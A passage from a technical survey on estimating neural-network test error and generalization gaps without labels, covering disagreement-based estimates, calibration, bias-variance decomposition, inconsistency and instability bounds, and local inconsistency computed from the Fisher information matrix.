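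The argument also holds without separate training runs. If a single network's softmax probabilities are calibrated, two answers drawn at random from them would disagree as often as one such answer is wrong, as Jiang and colleagues also remark. In theory, the only reason to train a second network is that vote shares may be better calibrated than one network's own confidence.

Kirsch and Gal's main practical objection is that the method is circular. The theorem guarantees an accurate estimate only if the ensemble is calibrated on the data in question, and checking this requires labels, which could be used to measure the test error directly.

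Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a preprint of this criticism. They acknowledge that they can't say when calibration will hold, and that an evaluator who doesn't know this in advance would need labeled test data, which the method is meant to avoid. They also suggest that calibration may be safe to assume when the test data come from the training distribution. But CACE reached 0.39 in their CIFAR-100 results for networks with a shared training set, which is a reason for caution even in that case.

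Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration stays constant. They trained 25 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They measured calibration error first on the images on which the networks disagreed least, then recalculated it as they added images with more disagreement. On both datasets, CACE, ECE and class-wise calibration error all rose as disagreement increased, and they were higher overall on CINIC-10. The pattern was the same for pretrained models on ImageNet and on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. So calibration is worst where disagreement is high, which is where an evaluator most needs a reliable estimate.

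The difference between test error and disagreement flattened out instead of growing in the same way, and test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset. This was not because few images had high disagreement, since on CINIC-10 the first group contained 50,000 images and each later step added about 10,000. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the calibration measures don't explain the match between error and disagreement.

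These results don't contradict the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on the difference between disagreement and test error. CACE adds up the absolute calibration errors, while the difference depends on their signs, so errors at separate vote shares can cancel, though the theorem gives no reason to expect that they will. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison of four training conditions, a larger CACE went with a larger difference. Calibration seems to explain why some training setups give better estimates than others, but not why the estimates stay good as an ensemble's calibration gets worse.

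*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data, also suggests that disagreement can be useful without calibration. CACE was much higher on two shifted datasets, ImageNet-R and RxRx1, than on ImageNet. CACE was higher on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, yet agreement ranked models by accuracy better on RxRx1, with a rank correlation of 0.979 compared with 0.926 on ImageNet-R. Ranking is easier than estimating an error rate, though, because a bias shared by all the models doesn't change their order.

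Another way to avoid the circularity is to replace calibration with a verifiable assumption. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) compares the model of interest with a surrogate, a second model whose test loss has a proven upper bound. Adding a term for the disagreement between the two models to that bound gives a bound for the model of interest. The result is useful only if the surrogate has a tight bound and behaves much like the model of interest.

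### Why would an ensemble be calibrated?

Earlier researchers had found that single networks are usually overconfident and that ensembles of independently trained networks tend to be well calibrated. Most of that evidence concerns averaged softmax probabilities and the top class. Jiang and colleagues showed that ensembles that count each network's vote are also close to class-aggregated calibration, but they did not prove why. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* notes that this line of work also gives no conditions under which independently trained models will agree.

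A change of seed works almost as well as new training data, which is especially puzzling. Jiang and colleagues consider one possible explanation. Two runs with different data orders see different examples in their first few steps, and if those steps largely determine where training ends up, the runs would behave as if they had separate training sets. But this can't explain why runs with the same data order and different initial weights give similar results.

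They find another hypothesis more promising. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that images often contain several features that each indicate the right class, and that a network's initial weights influence which features it learns to rely on. Even runs trained on identical data would then err on different images. Allen-Zhu and Li used this to explain why ensembles are more accurate than single networks, but nobody has yet extended the explanation to calibration.

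Averaging doesn't always improve calibration. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used ensembles to forecast El Niño and La Niña, and the ensembles had a higher ECE than almost all of their members. Averaging tends to make predictions less confident and more accurate, which helps if the members are overconfident. These members were already well calibrated, so the ensembles became underconfident. A single vote, however, puts all its weight on one class, so it is overconfident whenever the model can be wrong. Averaging votes therefore changes confidence in the right direction, but not necessarily by the right amount.

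### Noisy labels

Votes across training runs can't be calibrated if the labels are noisy and every run predicts the most likely class for each input. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random in a task with two classes. Two ideal classifiers would never disagree, but each would have a test error of 10%. A nearest-neighbor classifier copies the label of the closest training example, including any noise. If that example is similar enough to the test input, its label is like a fresh draw of the test input's label. The classifier's test error is then 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and two such classifiers with separate training data also disagree 18% of the time.

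*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) generalizes this to learners that fit their training labels perfectly. The GDE holds exactly for the nearest-neighbor classifier. For learners that fit noisy labels but still predict well on new data, disagreement is lower than test error by the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. Disagreement therefore tracks the excess risk, the part of the test error above that minimum.

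In Nikolaou's main example, the Bayes risk is 15%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, fits 99.9% of the noisy training labels and has a test error of 15.5%. Nikolaou uses the entropy of the forest's predictions to measure how much they depend on the training sample. This entropy averages 0.045 bits, which with two classes means that two forests trained on separate samples disagree on at most 2.3% of inputs. Fitting the training data therefore does not guarantee that disagreement equals test error.

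Label noise is less of a problem for choosing between models, because the Bayes risk is the same for every candidate. Nikolaou trained each candidate on two disjoint halves of each of 15 real datasets with label noise, then chose the one whose predictions varied least. The performance gap between the chosen model and the best candidate was 60% smaller than when the model was chosen with a noisy labeled holdout set. The method works less well if some candidates underfit the data, because an underfit model's predictions can be stable but wrong. It can also fail if the noise affects some classes more than others.

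### Squared bias and variance

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2023) derives the same equality from the classical split of prediction error into bias and variance. Each model's output is a list of class probabilities, and the correct answer is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The squared bias on an input is the squared distance between the average output over all runs and the correct answer. The variance is the average squared distance between a single run's output and that average. The expected squared error of one run is the squared bias plus the variance.

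If each run puts all its probability on one class, two different answers are always a squared distance of 2 apart. Both rates then follow directly:

- expected disagreement = variance
- expected test error = ½ (squared bias + variance)

Test error minus disagreement is therefore half the amount by which squared bias exceeds variance, with both averaged over inputs. The GDE holds exactly when these two averages are equal, which calibration guarantees. In the example with an 80% vote share, the variance is 0.32, and the squared bias is 0.08 when the majority is right and 1.28 when it is wrong. If the majority is right on 80 of 100 inputs, the squared bias averages 0.32, equal to the variance, and the error is also 0.32. If it is right on only 60, the squared bias averages 0.56 and the error is 0.44.

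Chen and colleagues also found that squared bias and variance match closely on individual images when computed from softmax probabilities instead of votes. They regressed log variance on log squared bias for residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The fit explained at least 97.7% of the variation, with a slope close to 1. Results were similar whether or not they resampled the training data for each run. The match was much weaker in small networks. It also held only for correctly classified images, since squared bias was larger than variance on misclassified ones.

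Chen and colleagues suggest using the variance to estimate the error on individual inputs. But without labels, we can't tell which inputs the model has classified correctly, so we don't know where the match applies. For votes, the squared bias and the variance are equal only on average. In the example, when the majority is right, the squared bias is 0.08 and the variance is 0.32.

Chen and colleagues offer a second explanation for the match, based on neural collapse instead of calibration. Neural collapse is the tendency of a network's final-layer features to cluster tightly around one point per class late in training. They assume that the features of test images scatter around these points with a particular kind of random noise. For two classes, this implies that the squared bias is at most about three times the variance. The result is too weak to explain an equality because the squared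 bias could still be far smaller than the variance.

If KL divergence replaces squared distance, bias and variance can differ even under perfect calibration. Chen and colleagues give an example with two equally likely classes and two networks. One network assigns the classes probabilities ε and 1 − ε, and the other assigns them 1 − ε and ε. The average prediction is always 50–50, which is correct, and the bias is always ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But the variance is zero when ε is ½ and grows without limit as ε approaches 0. The ratio of bias to variance can therefore take any positive value, so the GDE does not justify using KL divergence between runs as an estimate of test loss.

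## How does inconsistency between training runs bound the generalization gap?

Johnson and Zhang proved an upper bound on the average generalization gap, which is test loss minus training loss. The bound is small when a training procedure gives similar outputs from run to run and its weights depend little on the particular training examples. An evaluator can estimate the variation in outputs from unlabeled inputs, but nobody can measure how strongly a real network's weights depend on its training data. The bound therefore gives a reason to rank training procedures by how much their outputs vary, but doesn't give a value for the gap. In experiments, this ranking was reliable only among procedures with equally little random noise in their final weights.

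### Variation in outputs and weights

Let f(θ, x) be the output probabilities of a model with weights θ on input x. Let f̄_Z(x) be the average output of all the models that a procedure could produce from training set Z. Johnson and Zhang define two measures of how much outputs vary, both in nats:

- **Inconsistency (Inc)** is the expected value of KL(f(θ, x) ‖ f(θ′, x)), where θ and θ′ come from two runs on the same training set.
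- **Instability (Inst)** is the expected value of KL(f̄_Z(x) ‖ f̄_Z′(x)), where Z and Z′ are two independent training sets.

Inc reflects the random seed. Inst reflects the choice of training examples, because averaging over runs removes the effect of the seed.

Suppose one run gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a cat, and another run on the same data gives it 70%. KL divergence depends on the order of the two outputs, but averaged over both orders it is 0.135 nats, which adds to Inc. If the runs on every training set split evenly between 90% and 70%, the average output is always 80%, so the photograph adds nothing to Inst. Suppose instead that every run on one training set gives 80% and every run on another gives 60%. Runs on the same data never differ, so Inc is zero, but the divergence between the two averages adds 0.098 nats to Inst.

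The third quantity in the bound is MI, the mutual information between the weights and the training set. It measures how much one can infer from the final weights about which examples were in the training set, also in nats. It equals the expected KL divergence between the distribution of weights given one training set and the distribution averaged over training sets. A training procedure that ignores its data has an MI of zero.

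### The theorem

The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the test distribution and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the loss is Lipschitz in the outputs, meaning that for some constant γ, the loss changes by at most γ/2 times the sum of the absolute changes in the output probabilities.

One loss that qualifies is the probability that an answer sampled from the model's output probabilities is wrong. If the output changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3), the absolute changes sum to 0.4 and this loss changes by 0.2, so γ is 1.

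With n training examples, the theorem states that

expected gap ≤ γ²ψ(λ)λ(Inc + Inst) + MI/(λn)

for every λ > 0, where ψ(λ) = (e^λ − λ − 1)/λ². The first term grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the best bound comes from the value of λ that minimizes their sum. If MI is at most nγ²(Inc + Inst), a convenient choice of λ gives a simpler but slightly weaker form:

expected gap ≤ 2γ√((Inc + Inst) × MI/n)

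The proof has four main steps:

1. Average the outputs over all training sets and all runs to get a reference predictor, and subtract its loss on each example from the model's loss. The reference doesn't depend on the training set at hand, so its expected training loss equals its expected test loss, and the subtraction leaves the expected gap unchanged.
2. If the weights were independent of the training set, the expected gap would be zero. Real training fits the weights to the examples, including their chance patterns, and MI limits how far this can widen the gap. This step produces the term MI/(λn).
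3. Chance patterns matter less when the model's loss is close to the reference's loss on most examples. By the Lipschitz assumption, the average squared difference between the two losses is at most γ²/4 times the average squared distance between the two outputs.
4. Split that distance in two, from the model's output to the average for its own training set, and from there to the reference. Pinsker's inequality, which limits the squared distance between two distributions to twice their KL divergence, then shows that the average squared distance is at most 4(Inc + Inst).

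As an invented example, suppose γ = 1, Inc + Inst = 0.1, MI = 500 and n = 50,000. MI is below the simpler form's limit of 5,000, so that form applies and gives 2√(0.1 × 500/50,000) ≈ 0.063. Test loss would then exceed training loss by at most 0.063 on average. Choosing the best λ in the full theorem lowers this bound to about 0.048.

In 2017, Xu and Raginsky proved a bound that uses MI but not the outputs. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) gives its general form, which for a loss between 0 and 1 becomes √(MI/(2n)), or 0.071 in the example. Johnson and Zhang's bound is lower here because the outputs vary so little. With γ = 1, it can be lower only if Inc + Inst is below 0.25. In Johnson and Zhang's first experiments on CIFAR-10, the sum was about 0.3 or more, so the older bound would have been tighter. The new theorem adds a connection between the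 gap and a quantity that an evaluator can estimate without labels.

The bound also holds only on average over training sets and runs. An individual model can have a larger gap than the bound allows.

### Why KL divergence instead of class disagreement

The proof needs a measure that limits how much the loss can differ between models, and the disagreement rate doesn't do this. Two models that output (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) disagree, but their KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats, and their probabilities of a wrong answer differ by only 0.02, whichever class is right. Two models that output (0.99, 0.01) and (0.6, 0.4) agree, but their KL divergence is 0.46 nats, and if the first class is right, their probabilities of a wrong answer are 0.01 and 0.4.

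Two models can predict the same label for every input and still have very different losses, because the loss also depends on confidence. Comparing only the labels is reasonable when estimating test error, which doesn't depend on confidence, but not when bounding the loss.

However, KL divergence has no upper limit and can be large when one model is almost certain and the other is not. In the second example, reversing the order of the outputs raises the divergence from 0.46 to 1.18 nats. A few inputs with confident, conflicting outputs can therefore dominate the average.

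### Mutual information in real networks

An evaluator would need an upper bound on MI to turn the theorem into a guarantee. Johnson and Zhang say that sampling could in theory estimate MI, but that a reasonably good estimate for a deep network would take too much computation. Each sample requires a complete training run on a new training set and yields perhaps millions of weights.

Theoretical results suggest that large mutual information (MI) would be hard to measure even with ample compute. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), McAllester and Stratos showed that a high-confidence lower bound on KL divergence estimated from N samples can't exceed the order of ln N without further assumptions. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that confirming a given MI takes a number of samples exponential in the MI. For the invented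 value of 500 nats, that is on the order of e^500, or about 10^217, training runs. These results concern lower bounds, while a guarantee would need an upper bound, but they show how little we can learn about a large MI by sampling.

MI is also probably large. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_{\alpha}$* (Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee, 2026) describes it as growing in proportion to the number of weights, which makes the 2017 bound useless for deep networks. For example, if a network has ten million weights and each adds 0.01 nats, MI is 100,000 nats. With 50,000 training examples, the 2017 bound is 1, the largest gap possible for a loss between 0 and 1.

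Bounds of this kind are even less useful when training is deterministic. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) notes that they become infinite or trivial when the training data completely determine the weights. Johnson and Zhang intended their analysis for random training procedures.

Some later bounds don't use the weights. The 2021 paper instead measures the information in a model's predictions, and its most efficient classification bound requires only the mutual information between a pair of predictions and a binary variable. But according to *Bound to Disagree*, computable information-theoretic bounds require labeled data beyond the training set. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues replace mutual information with a family of other measures of how much the weights depend on the data, but these too are difficult to estimate directly in large models.

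*Bound to Disagree* bounds a model's error by measuring its disagreement with a second model whose own error has a proven upper bound. Unlabeled data were enough to measure the disagreement, but bounding the second model's error required labels. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%, the best upper bound was 17.36%, with 99% confidence. On MNIST, the bound was 1.79% and the test error 0.50%. In both cases, the second model was trained on a random subset of the labeled data and tested on the rest. When the bound on the second model came from compressing it instead, the CIFAR-10 bound rose to 35.06%.

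Without a value for MI, we can use Johnson and Zhang's theorem only to suggest a ranking of training procedures. If several procedures have similar MI and the same number of training examples, the one with the lowest Inc + Inst has the lowest bound. It may still not have the smallest generalization gap, because a procedure's gap can be far below its bound.

### The trade-off in randomness

MI probably changes with the amount of randomness in training. A more random procedure spreads its final weights over a wider region, so the weights depend less on the particular training set and MI falls. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) interprets common techniques such as gradient noise, data augmentation, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) this way. But spreading out the weights also makes runs differ more, which raises Inc.

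In the simpler form of the bound, MI and Inc + Inst appear only as a product. If one procedure has an Inc + Inst of 0.5 and an MI of 800, and a noisier one has an Inc + Inst of 1.0 and an MI of 400, both products are 400 and the bounds are identical. An evaluator who knew only Inc + Inst would still rate the noisier procedure as twice as bad.

An untrained network's weights are random and independent of the data, so MI, Inst and the gap are all zero. But two untrained networks with different random weights give different outputs, so Inc is above zero. The theorem's bound correctly shrinks to zero as λ does, but Inc alone would wrongly suggest a gap. Johnson and Zhang therefore excluded a few procedures with very high training loss from their analysis, using cut-offs of 0.3 for CIFAR-10, 2.0 for CIFAR-100 and 3.0 for ImageNet.

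### Estimating Inc and Inst

To estimate both quantities for one training procedure, Johnson and Zhang used K disjoint training sets and J runs on each:

1. Train J models on each of the K training sets, with a different seed for each run.
2. Run all the models on held-out inputs, ignoring any labels.
3. For Inc, compute the KL divergence between models that share a training set, and average over pairs and inputs.
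4. For Inst, average the outputs of the J models for each training set, then compute the KL divergence between these averages and average again.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, eight runs on each of four training sets give 112 pairs of models for Inc but only six pairs of averages for Inst. On ImageNet, four runs on each of four training sets give 24 pairs for Inc and six for Inst.

The estimate of Inst is likely to be somewhat too high, because an average over a few runs still contains some of the variation between them. Suppose two training sets lead to the same average output over infinitely many runs. The averages estimated from J runs on each would still differ. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when differences are small, so the estimate of Inst would be about Inc/J instead of zero, which is a quarter of Inc with four runs and an eighth with eight.

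The experiments also depart from the theorem in their choice of loss. The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and 1, which can't produce a gap above 1, but some of the CIFAR-100 gaps in the graphs are between 1.5 and 3.5. Values this large are typical of cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right class, and has no upper limit. Capping the cross-entropy would satisfy the assumptions, but *Bound to Disagree* notes that the Lipschitz constant is then typically so large that that paper's own bounds become useless. The experiments therefore test whether the ranking that the theorem suggests holds more widely, rather than testing the bound itself.

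### Noise at the end of training

Johnson and Zhang first varied only the length of training and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. They used four learning rates per dataset, with the largest eight or ten times the smallest, and kept the rate constant throughout each run. Training lasted from 25 to 2,000 passes through the data on the CIFAR datasets and from 10 to 200 on ImageNet.

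In one version of the experiment, each final model used a running average of its weights, based mostly on roughly the last thousand updates. With this averaging, procedures with a higher Inc + Inst tended to have a larger gap on all three datasets, whether or not they shared a learning rate. The two quantities also moved together during training. On the CIFAR datasets, the gap sometimes rose for most of training and then started to fall, and Inc + Inst started to fall at about the same point.

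When each model instead kept the weights from its last update, Inc + Inst still ranked procedures by generalization gap if they had the same learning rate, but not if their learning rates differed. Among procedures with the same gap, those with higher learning rates had higher Inc + Inst. The table shows the approximate ranges in the paper's graphs for the two versions.

| Dataset | Gap with averaging | Inc + Inst with averaging | Gap without averaging | Inc + Inst without averaging |
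|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4–1.2 | 0.3–1.1 | 0.7–1.5 | 1–2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5–3 | 0.5–2.5 | 1.5–3.5 | 2–5 |
| ImageNet | 0–2 | 0–1.2 | 0.5–2 | 1–2.5 |

On ImageNet, the largest gaps were about the same in both versions, but the top of the range for Inc + Inst roughly doubled. The table also shows why a single value of Inc + Inst is a poor guide to the gap. On CIFAR-10, a value of 1 nat could go with a gap near the top of the range with averaging, or near the bottom without it.

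Johnson and Zhang traced the problem to Inc, which rose substantially at higher learning rates while Inst changed little. At a constant learning rate, stochastic gradient descent keeps moving around a minimum of the loss instead of settling there, and the last few batches push the weights in a random direction. A higher learning rate makes each push larger, so two runs end up further apart. The same noise probably lowers MI, which would offset some of the increase in Inc, but an evaluator can't observe this.

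They concluded that Inc + Inst reliably ranks training procedures by generalization gap only when the randomness at the end of training is equally low in all of them. However, Inc + Inst also correctly ranked procedures that shared a learning rate, even when this randomness was high, which suggests that equal randomness matters more than low randomness. Removing nearly all the randomness is a practical way to make it equal.

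The two standard ways to reduce the noise in the final weights are to lower the learning rate toward zero, so that the last updates are tiny, and to average the weights over many updates, so that the random pushes largely cancel. *A Stable Whitening Optimizer for Efficient Neural Network Training* (2025) recommends averaging because it allows large, fast updates without leaving all their noise in the final weights. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), averaged weights performed much like weights from a run with a faster decay in learning rate, but replacing the decay entirely with averaging gave consistently worse results across a suite of training benchmarks. Procedures that use different methods may therefore finish with somewhat different amounts of noise.

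Johnson and Zhang tested their condition on a wider set of procedures, all of which used either averaging or a learning rate that fell to zero. The CIFAR-10 procedures also differed in network architecture, batch size, weight decay and data augmentation, while the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet procedures varied less. Inc + Inst and the gap were positively correlated on all three datasets, even though the procedures reduced noise in different ways. But Johnson and Zhang had arrived at the condition using the same datasets, so the test supports it for new training settings but not for new kinds of data.

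An evaluator can check the condition without labels by looking at the training settings to see whether the procedure used averaging or a decaying learning rate. Johnson and Zhang also note that procedures that perform well usually meet it. In their experiments, however, meeting it was not enough to make disagreement equal test error, so the two label-free methods need separate checks.

### Using Inc alone

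Johnson and Zhang found that when the final noise was low, Inc alone ranked procedures almost as well as Inc + Inst. Inst was not negligible, since it covered a similar range to Inc on all three datasets in the experiments with weight averaging. Each also predicted the gap by itself, both within and across learning rates. If two measures rank procedures in nearly the same order, adding them changes that order very little. Without averaging, the learning rate raised Inc but not Inst, so the two no longer rose and fell together.

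Dropping Inst makes the method much more practical, because estimating Inst requires several disjoint training sets. To create these sets, Johnson and Zhang had trained each model on only a small part of the data. Inc needs just one training set, so every model can learn from all the labeled data. Johnson and Zhang's later experiments therefore used full-size training sets to compare Inc with sharpness and to test whether encouraging consistency during training improves the models.

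However, the theorem doesn't justify leaving out Inst. Kernel regression involves no randomness, so its Inc is zero however large its gap is, while Inst would still reflect differences between training sets. Inc can replace the sum only if variation between seeds rises and falls with variation between training sets. It did for the networks in these experiments, but it may not for other learners.

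Even Inc alone requires at least two complete training runs for each procedure compared, and more for a precise estimate. It also measures the procedure rather than any single model, so it doesn't help someone who has a trained network but can't repeat the training. Kim and colleagues cite this dependence on several models as the main obstacle to using inconsistency in practice, and their weight-perturbation method needs only one model.

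## Can perturbing one trained model replace retraining?

Perturbing the weights of one trained model can replace retraining only if retrained models differ from each other in much the same way as perturbed ones do. Networks trained from different initial weights end up far apart, and their predictions differ more than those of randomly perturbed copies. Local inconsistency (LI), which Kim and colleagues proposed in *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization*, is still a well-defined property of a single model. It takes little compute to estimate and is closely related to the curvature of the loss. But the two theoretical arguments for it, a bound on test loss and a link to inconsistency between runs (Inc), offer very little insight into large networks.

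### Definition and approximation

LI is the largest average change in a model's output probabilities f(θ, x) that any weight change δ of length at most ρ can cause:

LI = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of E_x[KL(f(θ, x) ‖ f(θ + δ, x))]

The length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. The same δ applies to every input, so LI is high only if a single δ changes the outputs substantially on average.

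For small ρ, we can approximate the maximum by expanding the KL divergence in powers of δ:

1. When δ = 0, the two outputs are equal and the divergence is zero.
2. The divergence is never negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum and there is no first-order term.
3. The second-order term is ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. The error is of order ‖δ‖³.
4. An eigenvector of F is a direction that F only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Among all weight changes of length ρ, the one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, gives the largest second-order term.

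The result is

LI ≈ ½ρ²λmax(F)

The usual definition of F involves labels, but they are labels drawn at random from the model's own output probabilities. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, describe F as the curvature of the loss when such sampled labels replace the true ones. Averaging over the sampled labels gives a formula without any labels:

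F = E_x[Jᵀ(diag(f) − ffᵀ)J]

Here J contains the derivatives of the pre-softmax class scores z₁ to z_C with respect to the weights. An evaluator therefore needs only the model and some inputs.

With two classes, the formula reduces to the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where p is the probability of the first class and g is the gradient of z₁ − z₂. If p is 0.8 and a weight change raises z₁ − z₂ by 0.1, the approximation gives ½ × 0.16 × 0.1² = 0.00080 nats, and the exact divergence is 0.00078. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and only 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so inputs with uncertain predictions tend to contribute most to LI.

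### Finding the worst perturbation

Suppose a model has two weights, and F has eigenvalues 8 and 0.5 along the two axes. With ρ = 0.1, LI is about ½ × 0.01 × 8 = 0.04 nats. A change of the same length along the axis with eigenvalue 0.5 would alter the outputs by only 0.0025 nats.

For a real network, F is too large to write down. WRN-28-2, a small image classifier in Johnson and Zhang's experiments, has 1.5 million weights, so its F has over two trillion entries. Kim and colleagues' algorithm never computes F itself:

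1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the expected KL divergence with respect to δ on unlabeled inputs.
3. Replace δ with a vector of length ρ in the direction of that gradient.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K gradient computations, then report the KL divergence at the final δ.

The initial δ must be random because the gradient at δ = 0 is zero. For small δ the gradient is approximately Fδ, so each round multiplies the part of δ along each eigenvector of F by its eigenvalue. This is power iteration, a standard way to find the top eigenvector of a matrix.

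In the two-weight example, one step from the direction (1, 1) gives (8, 0.5). Rescaled to length 0.1, this is (0.0998, 0.0062), which is within 4 degrees of the top eigenvector. This change produces a divergence of 0.0399 nats, close to the maximum of 0.04, while a change of the same length in the original direction produces 0.0213.

One step can be too few in a large network, because a random start has only a tiny component along any single direction. For example, if F had one eigenvalue of 8 and a million of 0.01, the top direction would typically account for only about 39% of the squared length of δ after one step, since 8² = 64 and a million times 0.01² is 100. After two steps, it would account for nearly all of it.

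Kim and colleagues found that three steps approximated LI well enough on WRN-28-2. For a single step, they suggest averaging the estimates from about ten random starts, which is more stable than using one estimate. However, the largest of the ten would be closer to LI as defined, because LI is a maximum over allowed perturbations and every estimate is therefore a lower bound on it for the inputs used.

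With 5,000 inputs, three steps take about as much computation as 120 training updates on batches of 128 images. A standard CIFAR-10 run of 200 passes through the data takes about 78,000 updates.

Kim and colleagues checked the algorithm against an exact answer on a fully connected network with 5,393 weights, small enough that F can be computed in full. The network classified two-dimensional points drawn from three Gaussian clusters. The algorithm recovered 99.77% of the exact maximum, and its perturbation had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the top eigenvector (1 is a perfect match). With K = 10, the estimate stayed close to the exact value throughout training.

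Another test used 10,000 random starts with one step each. Nearly all the resulting perturbations lay almost entirely in the span of the top three eigenvectors. Such a perturbation visibly moved the boundaries between the predicted classes, while random noise of the same length barely did. This check shows that the algorithm works when a few eigenvalues dominate. For larger networks, the only available comparison is with another approximate search.

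### Relation to the curvature of the loss

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax(H), is a common measure of sharpness. At a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a small distance ρ in the worst direction raises the loss by about ½ρ²λmax(H), which is the expression for LI with H in place of F.

The two matrices are related. Take cross-entropy loss on one example, and let y be a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

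1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the class scores is f − y, so the gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀ(f − y).
2. Differentiating again gives two terms, because both f and J depend on the weights. The change in f gives Jᵀ(diag(f) − ffᵀ)J, which is the example's contribution to F.
3. The change in J gives Σ(f_k − y_k)∇²z_k, where ∇²z_k is the matrix of second derivatives of the score for class k.

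Averaging over the training examples gives H = F + R, where the residual R is the average of the last term. The labels appear only in R, which Dauphin and colleagues call the nonlinear modeling error and *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) calls the "functional Hessian". If the network gives nearly all its probability to the correct class on every training example, f − y is close to zero, and so is R. The largest eigenvalue of H can exceed that of F by at most the size of R.

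But F also shrinks. With two classes and a probability p for the correct one, F contains the factor p(1 − p) and R contains 1 − p. At p = 0.99, these factors are 0.0099 and 0.01. They go to zero at the same rate as p approaches 1, so R can become tiny and still be a substantial fraction of H. Whether F dominates also depends on the network's first and second derivatives, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee that it does.

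The better evidence for using F comes from measurements. According to *DOME* (2025), earlier studies of trained networks found that the largest eigenvalues of H are closely tied to F. LI on the training inputs is therefore probably a reasonable guide to the sharpest curvature of a well-fitted model. The relation is less direct on held-out inputs, which Kim and colleagues used when they compared LI with the generalization gap, because F and the training-loss Hessian are then averaged over different examples.

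The residual can matter a lot earlier in training. Dauphin and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with two activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside a network. ReLU has a sharp corner and no curvature elsewhere, while GELU is smooth. Both networks reached 76.8% test accuracy with ordinary training, but penalizing the size of the loss gradient improved the GELU network and harmed the ReLU one. They traced the difference to R, which depends on the activation function's second derivative. F omits this information because it contains only first derivatives of the network's scores.

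### A bound that is too large to use

Kim and colleagues also give an upper bound on test loss. For m weights and n training examples, it states that with probability at least 1 − ξ over the choice of training set,

test loss ≤ training loss + ½ρ²(λmax(F) + ε) + Tm^(3/2)ρ³/6 + (B/(2√n))√(m ln(1 + ‖θ‖²/ρ²) + 2 ln(1/ξ) + 4 ln(n + m) + O(1))

Here ε bounds the size of R, B is the largest possible loss, and T bounds the third derivatives of the loss. The theorem also assumes that adding random noise to the weights doesn't lower the test loss on average. Like Johnson and Zhang's theorem, it applies to cross-entropy only if the loss is capped.

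The bound comes from *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Luo, Truong and colleagues, 2025), which proved a version with λmax(H). Kim and colleagues replaced λmax(H) with λmax(F) + ε. The proof uses a distribution of models centered on θ, with independent Gaussian noise in each weight and a typical distance of ρ from θ. The last term of the bound accounts for choosing this distribution after seeing the data, and it grows with the number of weights.

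The average rise in training loss across the cloud depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues of H. Luo and colleagues bound this sum by m times the largest eigenvalue, where m is the number of eigenvalues. With eigenvalues of 8 and 0.5, the sum is 8.5 and the bound is 16. In a network with a million weights and only ten large eigenvalues, the bound can be 100,000 times too large. The proof is therefore about random perturbations, and it involves the worst direction only through this loose bound.

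The last term causes a bigger problem. Kim and colleagues' main statement shortens it to O(1/√n), which hides its dependence on m. For their WRN-28-2, with 1.5 million weights and 45,000 training images, m/n is about 33. Even if the logarithm ln(1 + ‖θ‖²/ρ²) were only 1, the last term would be about ½ × √33 × B, or 2.9B, so the bound would allow a test loss almost three times the largest possible one.

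The bound is informative only if its last term is below B, which requires m ln(1 + ‖θ‖²/ρ²) to be less than 4n. For this network, ρ would have to be at least 2.8 times the length of the weight vector. A perturbation that long is no longer local, so we have no reason to expect the second-order approximation to hold. The ρ³ term loosens the bound further, since it is about 300,000 times T even at ρ = 0.1.

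A bound that is too large can still rank models usefully, as Johnson and Zhang's may do for training procedures, but this one would rank large networks mainly by the length of their weight vectors. If ρ is 0.1 and two versions of WRN-28-2 have weight vectors of length 10 and 20, the bound's last term is about 8.8B for the first and 9.4B for the second. With B = 1, that difference of 0.6 is fifteen times the LI of 0.04 in the two-weight example.

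The bound also uses F on the training inputs, whose labels are already known, so it gives no reason to measure LI on unlabeled data. Experiments are needed to test whether LI tracks the generalization gap in practice and whether reducing it during training helps.

### The argument that LI approximates Inc

Kim and colleagues' second argument connects LI to Inc, the expected KL divergence between two runs on the same training set. It treats retrained models as small random perturbations of a single central solution:

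1. Suppose that the final weights of each run equal a central vector plus independent noise, with the same small variance s² in every direction.
2. The difference between two runs then has variance 2s² in every direction.
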